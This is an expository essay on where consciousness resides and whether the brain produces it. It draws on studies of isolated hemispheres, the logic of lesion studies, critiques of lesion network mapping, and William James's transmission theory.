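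Both hemispheres lost the fibres connecting them, but activity slowed markedly only in the isolated one. The main cause is therefore probably the loss of signals from the thalamus and brainstem. Earlier animal experiments had also suggested this. Bayne and colleagues describe isolated pieces of cortex, about the size of a single fold, that produced roughly one slow wave a second.

Unlike the cortex in natural sleep, the isolated cortex produced no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates. Its slow waves were also smaller and longer than those of healthy sleeping children, perhaps because the thalamus no longer synchronised them.

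### Weighing the networks against the slow waves

The MRI and EEG findings are compatible. Bauer and colleagues analysed fluctuations that each last roughly 12 to 110 seconds, so neurons could stop firing every second or two without disturbing the pattern. Surgeons had also left the long fibres within MA's and JJ's isolated hemispheres intact, so activity could spread along them whether or not it produced any experience.

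Similar networks persist in coma, general anaesthesia and deep sleep, so finding them in an isolated hemisphere is weak evidence that it is conscious. Bauer and colleagues point out that connections within the default mode network usually break down when people lose consciousness, but in the isolated hemispheres these connections appeared normal. This is the best evidence for an island of awareness so far, but it comes from eight patients. The loss of negative correlations is evidence against awareness, because it also occurs in unconscious people. Bauer and colleagues accept that, if the isolated hemispheres are conscious at all, their level of consciousness may be reduced.

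They also regard the network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. It may not even be necessary, since Colombo and colleagues note that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people have vivid experiences.

The slow waves are better evidence, because researchers have compared them with what sleepers report when woken. People are less likely to report a dream if slow waves were strong and fast waves weak just before they woke. But slow waves do not rule out experience. In a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, about 30 per cent of reports from deep (N3) sleep described an experience. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. So even an isolated hemisphere whose EEG exactly matched deep sleep might be having something like a dream.

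The type of slow wave in the isolated hemispheres may make this less likely. Large, steep waves, which probably reflect arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus, tend to accompany dream reports, while small, shallow waves that arise within the cortex tend to precede reports of no experience. The waves in the isolated hemispheres look more like the small, shallow kind, but the recordings used only 19 electrodes, too few to be sure. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. The present evidence makes that more likely than a rich inner life, but the recordings cannot rule one out.

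### Whether the cortex alone is enough

A healthy isolated hemisphere might be conscious even if these are not. Surgeons isolate only diseased tissue, and in the Milan children the diseased side already had a slower EEG than normal before the operation. The slowing after surgery was similar in children with malformed cortex and in those with damage from around birth, so neither condition alone explains it. However, disease can change the effect of disconnection. *Electrophysiological sequelae of hemispherotomy* describes recordings made from the brain surface of five patients during surgery. Disconnection reduced the power of the waves in cortex around old strokes, but increased that of both slow and fast waves in the two patients with other diseases.

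As with coma after a brainstem stroke, a negative result also cannot show whether the deep structures enable consciousness or are part of its substrate. To learn more, researchers would have to stimulate the isolated cortex to replace the arousing signals it has lost. If waking activity returned, the deep structures would look more like an enabling condition for that activity, though researchers would still have to find out whether the hemisphere was conscious. If waking activity did not return, the stimulation might have been the wrong kind.

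Time alone does not seem to restore waking activity in the isolated hemispheres, which still produced slow waves up to three years after surgery. Some animals regained a waking EEG within about a month after experimenters cut through the midbrain. This difference may be because the animals' cortex was still connected to the thalamus, or because their brains were healthy before the operation.

Every measure of consciousness faces a further problem here. In their 2020 reply, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen point out that thresholds such as the complexity index's come from people who could show they were conscious, which an island of awareness by definition cannot do. They also doubt that a single number can capture consciousness, which includes a first-person perspective and a sense of the present moment.

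Bayne and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Researchers can check a measure against later reports from dreamers and people given ketamine. Confidence should grow as different measures agree, much as scientists learned to trust thermometers before they understood heat. This answer is good for unresponsive patients whose deep structures still work, but weaker for an isolated hemisphere, because everyone who has given such a report had a cortex connected to a thalamus and brainstem. In those people, slow waves might accompany unconsciousness because activity in the deep structures has changed, not because the waves themselves prevent experience.

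Theories of consciousness also disagree on what to look for. In the three children with a partial disconnection, the isolated tissue included no frontal lobe. Global workspace theory predicts that this tissue is unconscious whatever its EEG shows, because the theory requires activity that spreads through both frontal and parietal circuits. Under integrated information theory, which has no such requirement, the answer depends on the tissue's Φ.

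Colombo et al. and Bauer et al. suggest measuring the complexity index in isolated hemispheres, although Bayne et al. warn that stimulating a brain prone to epilepsy is risky. A high score would make it a serious possibility that the hemisphere is an island of awareness. A low score would be consistent with the slow waves, but the threshold for judging it low would still come from people with connected brains.

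Electrodes inside the skull could detect small areas of waking activity that a scalp EEG misses. In one patient with an isolated part of the frontal lobe, such electrodes instead recorded bursts of activity separated by silence, a pattern typical of very deep anaesthesia and profound coma. Where fibres for smell survive, researchers could test whether the isolated cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours. As with the words played to anaesthetised patients, a difference would show that the cortex still processes information from outside, but not that it experiences anything.

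## What loss after damage can show about location

When surgeons isolate a hemisphere, they know what they cut. Most of the evidence about where consciousness resides comes from injuries nobody planned, and researchers reason backwards from what the patient has lost. Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

- The patient had a certain experience before the injury.
- The injury destroyed one part of the brain and left the rest working as before.
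- The patient no longer has the experience.
- So the experience needed the destroyed part.
- An experience resides in whatever part of the brain it needs.
- So the experience resided in the destroyed part.

The same argument applies to consciousness as a whole if the patient falls into a coma. Conversely, if the experience survives, researchers infer that it did not need the destroyed part and so did not reside there.

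### Faults in the argument

The weakest step in inferring location from loss is the claim that an experience resides in whatever it needs, because then everything that makes an experience possible would count as a place where it resides. Coma after a stroke in the pons shows that wakefulness needs something there, but the pons may only keep the cortex awake.

An injury also rarely destroys just one structure. Fibres that join distant areas run through much of the brain, and a stroke can cut them along with the cells around them. For example, some people neglect one side of space after a stroke deep beneath the cortex. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* (2025) proposes that lost connections between areas of cortex may cause this. If so, the neglect provides little evidence about what the deep tissue itself does.

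Healthy tissue far from an injury can stop working properly because it no longer receives its usual signals. Neurologists call this diaschisis. The isolated hemispheres in Milan, with their sleep-like slow waves, are an extreme example. After a stroke, diaschisis often fades over weeks or months, so a patient tested in the first days may have deficits that the destroyed tissue alone would not cause.

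The patient may also have lost only the ability or the will to report. Boly and colleagues point out that people need their motor pathways to report an experience but not to have one. One woman with akinetic mutism had followed conversations throughout her silence, and anyone who took that silence for unconsciousness would have wrongly located consciousness in the damaged area.

Consciousness might survive the loss of a part that normally contributes to it, because of redundancy or reorganisation. With redundancy, two parts can do the same job, so losing either makes no difference. This may be why researchers can silence one type of brainstem cell after another in mice without ending wakefulness. With reorganisation, a part takes on new work over months or years, as probably happened in the adults who lost a hemisphere in childhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example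 of blind people, whose "visual" cortex takes part in hearing, language and handling numbers.

These faults are hard to tell apart in real patients, as a recent dispute about motion vision shows. LM's case helped to persuade researchers that seeing motion depends on an area called MT, towards the back of the brain. Lugtmeijer, de Haan and Scholte (2025), in *Reply*, defend a study of 307 stroke patients that found otherwise. Five of the nine patients with damage to MT still saw motion normally. Of the 25 patients who had trouble seeing motion, 21 had no damage to MT. Lugtmeijer and colleagues conclude that no single area is essential and that motion processing is spread over a network.

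Joseph Griffis and Aaron Boes, who criticised the study by Lugtmeijer and colleagues, think it should have tested MT directly instead of searching the whole brain for the strongest effect. The published figures partly support them. If all 307 patients took the motion test, 44 per cent of those with damage to MT had trouble with motion (4 of 9), compared with 7 per cent of the others (21 of 298). Chance would produce at least four cases among nine patients only about three times in a thousand. MT therefore probably contributes to seeing motion, even though many people manage without part of it. Incomplete lesions, backup pathways and compensation all occur, though Lugtmeijer and colleagues are right that using them to defend the old theory adds assumptions. The patient LM also had damage in both hemispheres, which a single stroke seldom causes.

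### A brain with three parts

Single lesions can be very misleading about where a function is located. Suppose a brain has three parts, A, B and C. A and B can each sustain some function alone, and C supplies both with power.

| Parts destroyed | What is left | Function |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B, with power | Present |
| A | B, with power | Present |
| B | A, with power | Present |
| C | A and B, without power | Lost |
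| A and B | Power only | Lost |
| A and C | B, without power | Lost |
| B and C | A, without power | Lost |

Suppose areas A and B can each perform a function alone, and area C only powers them. A researcher who saw only single lesions would wrongly conclude that C performs the function and A and B play no part, because losing C stops the function but losing only A or only B does not. Destroying A and B together would reveal the mistake, because the function would disappear although C was intact. But natural injuries seldom destroy exactly the right pair of areas and nothing else, and a brain divided into 100 areas has 4,950 possible pairs.

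Even the full table does not show which part sustains the function. Suppose instead that C sustained it and that A and B were two power supplies, either of which was enough. Every entry in the last column would be the same. Lesions can reveal which combinations of parts a function needs, but not what each part contributes. Finding that out would take a different experiment, such as destroying C and supplying power from outside. If the function returned, C was only the power supply.

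### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried lesions and other methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip that ran early Atari video games. They disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it permanently on, then tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the machine never drew its first picture.

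Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A further 200 transistors were each necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A part can be necessary for one task and not for others without being specialised for that task. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, and one game may need an operation that another does not. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the lesions that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors. Similarly, a brain area whose loss removes only colour vision may perform a more general operation on which colour vision depends. The harmless lesions are also ambiguous, because the test ended at the first picture and some of those transistors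 may matter later in the game.

Defenders of lesion studies can reply that brain injuries destroy large patches of tissue, not single components, and that the method works better at that scale. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. Those that cannot display video all have damaged video cards, so she correctly infers that video needs the card, although she still doesn't know how it works. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying a whole graphics chip might roughly reveal which parts do what, but they deny that locating a function is the same as understanding it. They are right, but a rough location is still useful if the question is only where consciousness resides.

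Brains also seem to suit the method better than this chip does. Jonas and Kording themselves say that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised. *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* (2026), which describes a newer way of analysing lesions, assumes that damage to some areas of cortex impairs a given task more than damage to others, and cites differences in the areas' cells and connections as support.

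Part of the trouble with the chip was that starting a game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single operation. Neuropsychologists try to design tests that isolate one ability, and can do this fairly well for colour or touch. Isolating consciousness is much harder, because any task that requires it also requires other abilities.

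### Sufficient activity and necessary tissue

A neural correlate of consciousness is usually defined as the smallest system whose activity is sufficient for an experience, whether or not it is also necessary. Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, doesn't require necessity because two different systems might each be sufficient for pain. Both would then be correlates of pain, although a person could lose either one and still feel pain.

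In the three-part brain, A and B are both correlates on this definition, as long as the power supply counts as a background condition. Neither is necessary, while C is necessary but not a correlate. Single lesions therefore identify only C and miss both correlates.

Lesions are more direct evidence about necessity than about sufficiency because they show whether an experience can occur without the lost tissue. To test whether some activity is sufficient, researchers have to produce it and see whether the experience follows. A patient who stays conscious after damage provides some evidence of sufficiency, since the remaining tissue must be enough for consciousness. For example, one hemisphere with the brainstem and other deep structures is enough. But most of that remaining tissue may be irrelevant.

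Comparing many conscious patients and keeping only the parts they all still have can miss the parts that generate experience. In the three-part brain, some patients would have lost A, others B and others C, so they would share only the power supply. People who stay conscious after losing very different parts of the cortex all keep a working brainstem. We would expect this whether the brainstem generates experience or only powers a cortex in which several areas can each sustain it.

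Another reason Chalmers considers lesion studies "methodologically dangerous" is that damage changes the brain's architecture. Activity that was enough for an experience in an intact brain may not be enough afterwards. Almost nobody thinks that a piece of visual cortex kept active in a jar would see anything. If a small cut just beyond an area abolished an experience but left the area active, the area could still be the right candidate in an intact brain. Chalmers would rather test candidates in normally working brains, using unusual sights and sounds or limited stimulation, and treat lesions as indirect evidence.

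However, recordings from intact brains also pick up activity that only leads to an experience or follows from it. *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) separates the substrate of an experience from its prerequisites and consequences, as de Graaf and Sack do. Its best example of a consequence comes from the inner part of the temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. Some neurons there fire only when a person reports recognising a picture, so reliably that researchers can tell from the firing alone whether the person recognised it. Yet people who have lost this region still see normally from moment to moment, and only fail to form lasting memories. Aru and colleagues infer that the firing is part of storing the experience rather than having it.

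In this case a lesion corrects what a recording seemed to show. But losing A was harmless too, so a harmless lesion proves that the lost activity was a consequence only if nothing else can do the same job. Aru and colleagues add that the tests must be sensitive enough to detect a subtle change in experience.

They also describe a way to separate the three without lesions, which Lucia Melloni and her colleagues tried in 2011. People looked for an image hidden in visual noise, sometimes knowing what to expect and sometimes not. Without expectations, EEG activity differed between seen and unseen images about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. This early difference vanished when people knew what to expect, although they saw the images about equally often, so it was probably a prerequisite. The later P300 wave differed only when people had to store the image in memory, which suggests that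 it is a consequence of seeing the image. A difference at about 200 milliseconds remained the best candidate for the substrate. The result weakens proposals to use the P300 as a sign of consciousness in split-brain patients, since an experience might occur without it.

### What makes a localisation more convincing

If a patient can no longer recognise objects but can still reach for them, recognition may be the harder task, which any damage might impair first. A second patient with the opposite problem rules this out, and neuropsychologists call such a pair a double dissociation. Chalmers describes a patient, DF, who could not identify an upright slot by sight but could easily post an envelope through it. Other patients can identify an object but cannot act on it appropriately. DF's damage affected a pathway along the lower part of the visual cortex, while the other patients' damage affected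 an upper pathway. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale concluded that conscious vision depends on the lower pathway.

Double dissociations show that two abilities do not depend on exactly the same tissue, but not that each ability has tissue of its own. If disabling one transistor in a processor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, that is a double dissociation, but neither transistor is specialised for a game. Consciousness as a whole cannot be doubly dissociated from its contents, because patients can stop experiencing colour and remain conscious, but nobody can experience colour without being conscious.

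The timing of tests matters because diaschisis is usually worst soon after an injury, whereas reorganisation takes time. A loss that appears at once and is still there years later is the best evidence that an experience needed the damaged tissue. If the experience returns, either diaschisis has faded or another part of the brain has taken over, and repeated scans may help to show which. A single test years later cannot distinguish between these, so it remains unclear whether BT's last centimetre of corpus callosum took on new functions or had been enough from the start.

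Magnetic pulses can briefly disturb an area of a healthy person's cortex, before the brain can reorganise much. Aru and colleagues point out that this lets researchers compare the same person with and without the disturbance. Researchers can also disturb several areas at once, which could expose a redundant pair like A and B. If nothing changes, they still have to show that the pulses had some effect. One experiment showed an effect for the upper outer prefrontal cortex on both sides, where pulses impaired people's ability to judge their own perception but not their ability to tell stimuli apart. This method cannot settle the dispute over the brainstem, which is too deep for the pulses to reach directly.

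The evidence for a location is also stronger when lesions, stimulation and recordings all point to it. Boly and colleagues give the example of faces. Seeing a face activates large areas at the back and underside of both hemispheres, so recordings alone would have implicated far too much tissue. But electrical stimulation disrupts face perception at only one place, on the underside of the right temporal lobe, and damage there can leave a person unable to recognise faces. Agreement between the methods is valuable because they tend to fail in different ways, though they share some faults. For example, an electrode can activate fibres that only pass through an area, and a stroke can cut them.

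Stimulation is less helpful for locating consciousness as a whole. Stimulating the brainstem can restore wakefulness to an anaesthetised animal, but one would expect this whether consciousness resides in the brainstem or the brainstem only enables it elsewhere.

### Lesion network mapping

Injuries in different places can cause the same symptom. Lesion network mapping tries to explain this by finding a network that all the injuries affect. Researchers first copy each patient's lesion onto a standard brain. They then use scans of healthy people, often about a thousand, to find the regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location. Finally, they overlay the patients' maps to find regions that most of them share. Fischer and colleagues used this approach to link the coma area in the pons to the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex.

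van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the resulting maps say very little about symptoms. They show that, apart from constants and optional thresholds, the procedure amounts to a single sum. Let *W* be a table of how closely each region's activity follows every other region's in healthy people. For each patient *s*, let *m*ₛ be a row of numbers with 1 for a region the lesion covers and 0 for the rest. The map is then

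map = Σₛ *m*ₛ*W*,

which means selecting the rows of *W* that match the lesions and adding them up. If the lesions are scattered widely, the result approaches the sum of all the rows, and that sum is the same whatever was wrong with the patients. Van den Heuvel and colleagues analysed 102 published maps and found a significant trace of this sum in 78 of them. Lesions placed at random often produced almost the same map as real ones.

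Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, reply in Askham (2026), *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, that they already check whether a map differs from those of other conditions. Van den Heuvel doubts that any further test can overcome the method's reliance on a single table.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, used a stricter check. They moved the lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving their sizes, shapes and overlap, and kept only regions that stood out in the real map. The maps for visual loss, amnesia and stuttering passed, and the one for visual loss pointed to the visual cortex and its relay in the thalamus. No regions remained in the map for migraine, which came from only 11 lesions, or in maps made from mixed or artificial lesions. Lesion network mapping can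 therefore find regions specific to a symptom, but a map that has not passed such a check is weak evidence.

This affects the coma findings because the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex are among the regions that appear most often in these maps, whatever the condition, although coma was not among the ten conditions in Cui and colleagues' data. Because the coma lesions lay close together, their map would mostly show what that part of the pons is connected to, not which of those connections matter for consciousness. The weaker link between the insula and cingulate in patients with disorders of consciousness is better evidence, because it was measured in the patients' own scans. Fischer and colleagues found the coma area itself by comparing the lesions directly, so its location does not depend on network mapping.

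### Markers tested only on people who can report

All these methods rely on reports or other signs that a person had an experience. Chalmers argues that no experiment can test the basic criteria for consciousness, because interpreting the results already requires such criteria. Cleeremans and colleagues still list valid tests for consciousness among the field's open challenges.

Researchers check a marker of consciousness, such as the complexity index, on people who can report their experiences and then apply it to people who cannot. But people who can report also have other intact abilities, such as memory. A marker that tracked memory instead of consciousness could classify all of them correctly and still be wrong about patients whose memory has failed.

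The choice of marker can therefore decide a dispute in advance. If a child with no working cortex smiles and cries, the child will count as unconscious if the marker is cortical activity and as conscious if the marker is smiling and crying, regardless of what the child feels.

Some patients who recover can later describe a time when they could not respond. Their descriptions help researchers check a marker of consciousness against brains more like those of patients who still cannot respond.

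## Whether dependence on the brain means that the brain produces consciousness

Brain damage can remove colour, motion, memory or consciousness altogether, and many people take this as proof that the brain produces consciousness. Written out, their argument is:

- Damage to the brain changes or ends consciousness in detailed ways.
- So consciousness depends on the brain.
- Whatever depends on the brain in this way is something the brain produces.
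- So the brain produces consciousness.

People rarely state the third step, and as a general rule it is false. Hershenov and Taylor, in *Split Brains*, mention the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's examples of walking, digesting and climbing mountains, which all need a working brain but are not activities of the brain alone. The brain also needs the lungs, yet nobody thinks the lungs produce thoughts. An essay in The New Atlantis makes the same point about a whole human life, which requires a working brain but consists of more than having one.

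Defenders of the production view can use the more modest premise that production best explains the dependence. Gennaro and Fishman (2015) argue against an afterlife in a similar way in *The Argument from Brain Damage Vindicated*. They accept that a correlation between brain damage and mental change is not the same as identity or causation, but they think the details of the correlation are exactly what one would expect if the mind cannot exist without the brain. Whether theirs is the best explanation depends on how well the alternatives explain the same details.

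### James's three kinds of function

The best-known alternative comes from *Human Immortality*, an 1898 lecture by the psychologist and philosopher William James. He granted, for the sake of argument, that all thought is a function of the brain, then distinguished three kinds of function.

A kettle has a productive function because it makes steam, as an electric circuit makes light and a waterfall makes power. The trigger of a crossbow has a permissive function because it removes the obstacle that holds the string, and the bow then springs back by itself. A prism, a lens or a piece of coloured glass has a transmissive function because it bends or filters light that comes from somewhere else. James's other example of transmission is the organ, whose keys let air out of a chest through one pipe or another without creating the air.

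If the brain produces consciousness, consciousness must stop when the brain does, but if the brain only transmits it, it need not. James imagined the material world as a veil over a larger conscious reality, and brains as the places where the veil lets some of it through. Each brain limits and colours what passes, much as the vocal cords shape breath into one person's voice. In his picture, when a brain dies, its stream of consciousness disappears from this world, but the larger reality it came from remains.

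James thought the production and transmission theories equally mysterious. Scientists observe only that brain activity and consciousness vary together, and both theories add something to that observation. We can understand how a kettle makes steam, because water and steam both consist of moving molecules. But neurons and experiences seem so unlike each other that saying neurons produce experiences explains very little.

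James preferred transmission partly because consciousness would not have to start from nothing in each new brain, and partly because it agreed with idealist philosophy. It would also explain how a medium could know a stranger's private affairs, or how someone could see an apparition of a person dying far away, and James believed that some such reports were true. Only this last reason can be checked by direct observation, and the reports would be evidence for his theory if they were reliable. Reports of lucidity in dementia and of near-death experiences are evidence of the same kind, but none so far involves a brain known to have been incapable of the experience at the time.

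The comparison with a prism also shows that the transmission view lacks independent evidence for its source of consciousness. We can see white light before it reaches the prism, and an organ builder can measure the air pressure in the wind chest when nobody is playing. Nobody has detected consciousness before it reaches a brain, though this does not refute James.

Several of James's contemporaries held similar views. IAI's *The brain doesn't create consciousness* names Frederic Myers, F. C. S. Schiller and Henri Bergson, and compares the brain to a window blind, which lets sunlight into a room when opened but does not make the light. Bergson used the comparison of a coat hanging on a nail, which Gomez-Marin and Arnau quote in *The False Problem of Consciousness*. If someone pulls out the nail, the coat falls, but the nail does not determine the coat's shape. This comparison is weaker than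 James's, because the details of experience do vary with the details of brain activity.

In 1954 the novelist Aldous Huxley called the brain a "reducing valve" that holds back most of a universal "Mind at Large" so that people can attend to what they need to survive. Closer to Truth's *Huxley's Mind at Large Filter Theory* traces the idea to Bergson, whose work Huxley knew largely through the philosopher C. D. Broad.

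### Masi's case against inferring identity from lesions

In *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, Masi (2023) criticises what he calls the "loss-of-function lesion premise", the assumption that mind and brain must be the same thing because lesions and drugs impair the mind. He says this assumption confuses correlation with causation.

When a surgeon removes tissue or an anaesthetist injects a drug, and a mental change reliably follows, the intervention caused the change. The charge that such evidence shows only correlation is therefore partly mistaken. Masi makes a better point with James's prism. Breaking a prism changes the colours on the wall, but the prism never produced the light. So lesions can show that the brain affects consciousness without showing that it produces consciousness or is identical with it.

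Masi also collects cases that he thinks count against identity, including people with no cerebellum, people with one hemisphere, the French civil servant with enormous ventricles, and children with hardly any cortex. He accepts that physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, could correctly explain each case by saying that the brain reorganised, that tissue was compressed and not lost, or that some connections survived surgery. But he thinks the cases together fit equally well with a mind that is fundamental and works through the brain, and that this view needs fewer separate explanations.

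However, there is also evidence for the physicalist explanations. In scans of severe hydrocephalus, the grey matter appears intact, and BT, who kept a centimetre of his corpus callosum, passed tests that patients with complete cuts failed. The cases are also among the best outcomes. Masi says that higher abilities remain substantially unaltered even after very large losses, but the civil servant's IQ was low, and many adults who have lost a hemisphere have no paid work. The transmission view doesn't explain the pattern more simply either. It would have to explain why consciousness passes easily through half a brain but not through two whole hemispheres when a small stroke has damaged the pons. The obvious explanation, which physicalists also give, is that the pons keeps the cortex awake.

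Masi's most interesting evidence concerns psychedelic drugs. In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and his colleagues gave people psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, during functional MRI. Blood flow in the brain decreased, especially in people who reported more intense experiences. Masi points out that this is surprising if richer experience requires more brain activity, but not if the brain works like Huxley's valve, which would let more through as it relaxed.

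But James's version of the theory leads to the opposite expectation. He supposed that the barrier to consciousness is lowest when the brain is fully active and rises in sleep. An increase in activity would therefore have fitted James's version, while the observed decrease fits Huxley's. Because the theory can accommodate either result, the decrease gives it little support. The production view doesn't require experience to increase with blood flow. Suppressing cells that normally restrain others can change brain activity a great deal while reducing the total. Later recordings of the brain's magnetic fields showed more varied activity under psilocybin, which fits theories that link rich experience to complex activity.

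### What the rival views predict

Philosophers disagree about what consciousness is, but most of their views lead to the same expectations about patients.

| View | What consciousness is | What damage should do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Certain brain activity itself | Remove the experience along with the activity |
| Functionalism | States defined by what they do, whatever carries them out | Remove the experience unless other tissue takes over the same role |
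| Property dualism | A non-physical property that accompanies certain brain activity by law | Remove the experience along with the activity |
| Soul dualism, independent version | A separate thing that needs the brain only for sensation and movement | Block sensation and movement but spare thought and character |
| Soul dualism, dependent version | A separate thing that cannot think without a brain | Impair any mental ability |
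| Idealism | The basis of reality, with brains as the outward appearance of minds | Appear together with a matching change in experience |
| Panpsychism | A basic feature of matter, which brains combine into human experience | Change or end human experience but leave its simplest ingredients |

Only the independent version of soul dualism predicts something clearly different. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued that if reason, emotion and consciousness took place in a separate soul, brain damage should hardly affect them. He thought that its actual effects on them came close to refuting soul dualism. Lycan (2009), a materialist defending dualism as well as he could, answers in *Giving Dualism its Due* that hardly any dualist believed in such an independent soul, and that Descartes knew the mind depended in detail on the brain. He suggests that a soul might need a brain for hard reasoning,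 as most people need a calculator.

Modern defenders of the soul generally accept this dependence. Hershenov and Taylor describe Peter Unger's comparison, in which a human and a cat have equally gifted souls, but the human's brain is a grand piano and the cat's is a kazoo. William Hasker goes further and holds that the brain generates the soul, as a magnet generates a magnetic field, so he accepts the production view while remaining a dualist. Property dualists usually accept that view too. The difficulty of explaining experience in physical terms is therefore a reason to doubt materialism, but it does not by itself cast doubt on the claim that brains produce consciousness.

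Identity theorists and functionalists can explain recovery differently. If a child's right hemisphere takes over language, a functionalist can say that different tissue now plays the same role, while an identity theorist can say that the new tissue has the same kind of activity. Deciding between them would require a precise account of when activity in different tissue counts as the same kind, and patients' abilities do not provide one.

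Idealists such as Gomez-Marin and Arnau also object that the brain we study is itself an object in conscious experience, so it is circular to say that it gives rise to conscious experience. They accept that lesions show "solidarity" between brain and mind but rightly deny that this amounts to equivalence. The charge of circularity is weaker, because knowing about brains only through experience does not mean that they are made of it.

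None of these theories predicts that damage to the underside of the occipital lobe will remove colour vision. We know this from neurology, and each theory has to be consistent with it. Even a long list of lesions therefore does little to help us decide between theories in which consciousness depends fully on the brain.

### Changes in memory, character and judgement

People often compare the brain to a radio or television. The NESS's *The Brain Is Not a Receiver* (2014) quotes the neuroscientist David Eagleman's version, in which someone who has never heard of radio finds a transistor radio. If the voices stop when he pulls out a wire, he might conclude that the wires produce the voices.

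Brain damage can change a person's memory or character while their consciousness stays clear, whereas a fault in a radio can distort or silence a broadcast but can't make the announcer forgetful or cruel. Gennaro and Fishman cite people with damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex, who are more inclined than others to judge attempted murder acceptable and who ignore the future consequences of their decisions. People with Alzheimer's disease may keep their older memories but lose recent ones, which can leave them with an outdated sense of who they are. Some people with a paralysed arm deny that it is even weak. Gennaro and Fishman also cite the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron bar went through his frontal lobes in 1848. The records of Gage's character are thin, so the tests on groups of patients are better evidence.

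Changes in character and memory after brain damage are a serious problem for the instrument theory, on which the mind stays whole and damage only blocks its messages to and from the body. In 1925, Broad gave the example of a cheerful, kind man who becomes morose and murderous after a head injury. Someone who holds the instrument theory would have to say that the man is as kind as ever, but that his damaged brain makes him express his kindness by attacking people with carving knives. Patients' accounts also count against the theory. People who recover a lost memory feel that something has returned to their minds, and they can tell this apart from recovering the ability to speak.

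James's comparison of the brain to coloured glass offers a better reply, because coloured glass changes the light itself. Damage to the brain could likewise change a person's thoughts and feelings, not only how he expresses them. His comparison with a pipe organ is also better than one with a radio. A radio receives a finished programme, but the air in an organ contains no tune, and which notes sound depends on the instrument and the player. If the brain similarly determined all the contents of a featureless consciousness, brain damage could alter memory, character and judgement in all the ways seen in patients.

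A commenter on *HP MOR and the Radio Fallacy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that musical instruments fail differently from brains. Removing a piano's middle C string silences one note, whereas brain damage is more like removing a string and finding that the piano can still play everything except Mozart. This counts against comparing the brain to a simple instrument. A transmitter as complicated as a brain could fail in complicated ways, but then its complexity alone would explain the failures.

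### What would be left without a brain

The more effects of brain damage James's reply explains, the less it leaves in a mind that is independent of the brain. Broad thought that if a mind had only general capacities and depended on the body to use any of them, it could hardly be called a mind. Gennaro and Fishman add that a soul that cannot remember, recognise, decide or feel without a brain is practically nothing.

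One answer is that bare awareness remains. Masi separates consciousness, meaning having any experience at all, from the mind's thoughts and memories, and allows that the brain might store memory without producing consciousness. That position is coherent, but without memories, character or thoughts, nothing would distinguish one person's awareness from another's. If this awareness also continued during coma or anaesthesia, nobody could later report it, because they would have formed no memory of it.

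Masi also doubts that memory is entirely in the brain. Flatworms can regrow a head, and in a 2013 experiment, worms that had done so kept traces of earlier training. But the rest of each worm's body had survived, so the result suggests that some memory is stored elsewhere in the body and gives no reason to think any is stored outside it. Masi then asks how memories can last when brain proteins are replaced within weeks. A pattern can outlast its parts, as a club can keep its rules after all its members have changed, but how the brain does this is still partly unknown.

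James wanted more than bare awareness to survive death. In a preface to the second edition, he suggested that each person's ordinary consciousness might be an extract from their own larger personality. Experiences might leave traces on this larger self, like stubs in a chequebook, which would preserve individual memories after death. But a person with amnesia cannot consult these traces, so James has to add that reaching them requires an intact brain. The traces then do not help explain how anyone remembers while alive. It is also unclear which character the larger self would have if an injury made a kind man violent for the last thirty years of his life.

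The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart suggested that the mind might need a brain only while it has a body. Stephen Braude compares the mind to a laptop that works differently in a docking station but can also run on its battery. Gennaro and Fishman reply that we know a laptop has a battery, whereas nobody has found a second source of power for the mind. McTaggart's suggestion remains possible, but the evidence from brain damage does not support it.

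### Working the evidence in odds

Gennaro and Fishman put their argument in terms of probability, and odds make it easier to see how far it reaches. The rule is

odds after a finding = odds before it × (probability of the finding on the first view ÷ probability of the finding on the second).

Suppose someone thinks the production view and the independent soul are equally likely, then learns that frontal damage changes moral judgement. If this finding has a probability of 0.9 under the production view and 0.3 under the independent soul view, the odds become 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or three to one for production. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can calculate the real ones.

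On James's theory, the brain shapes consciousness as it comes through. If that theory also gives the finding a probability of 0.9, the odds between it and production stay even. A thousand more patients would not change those odds, as long as both views predicted each case equally well. The Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* (2022) describes a sorting exercise by Keith Augustine, one of the book's editors, with two trays labelled "minds require brains to exist" and "minds do not require brains to exist". A finding that both views predict equally well belongs in neither tray.

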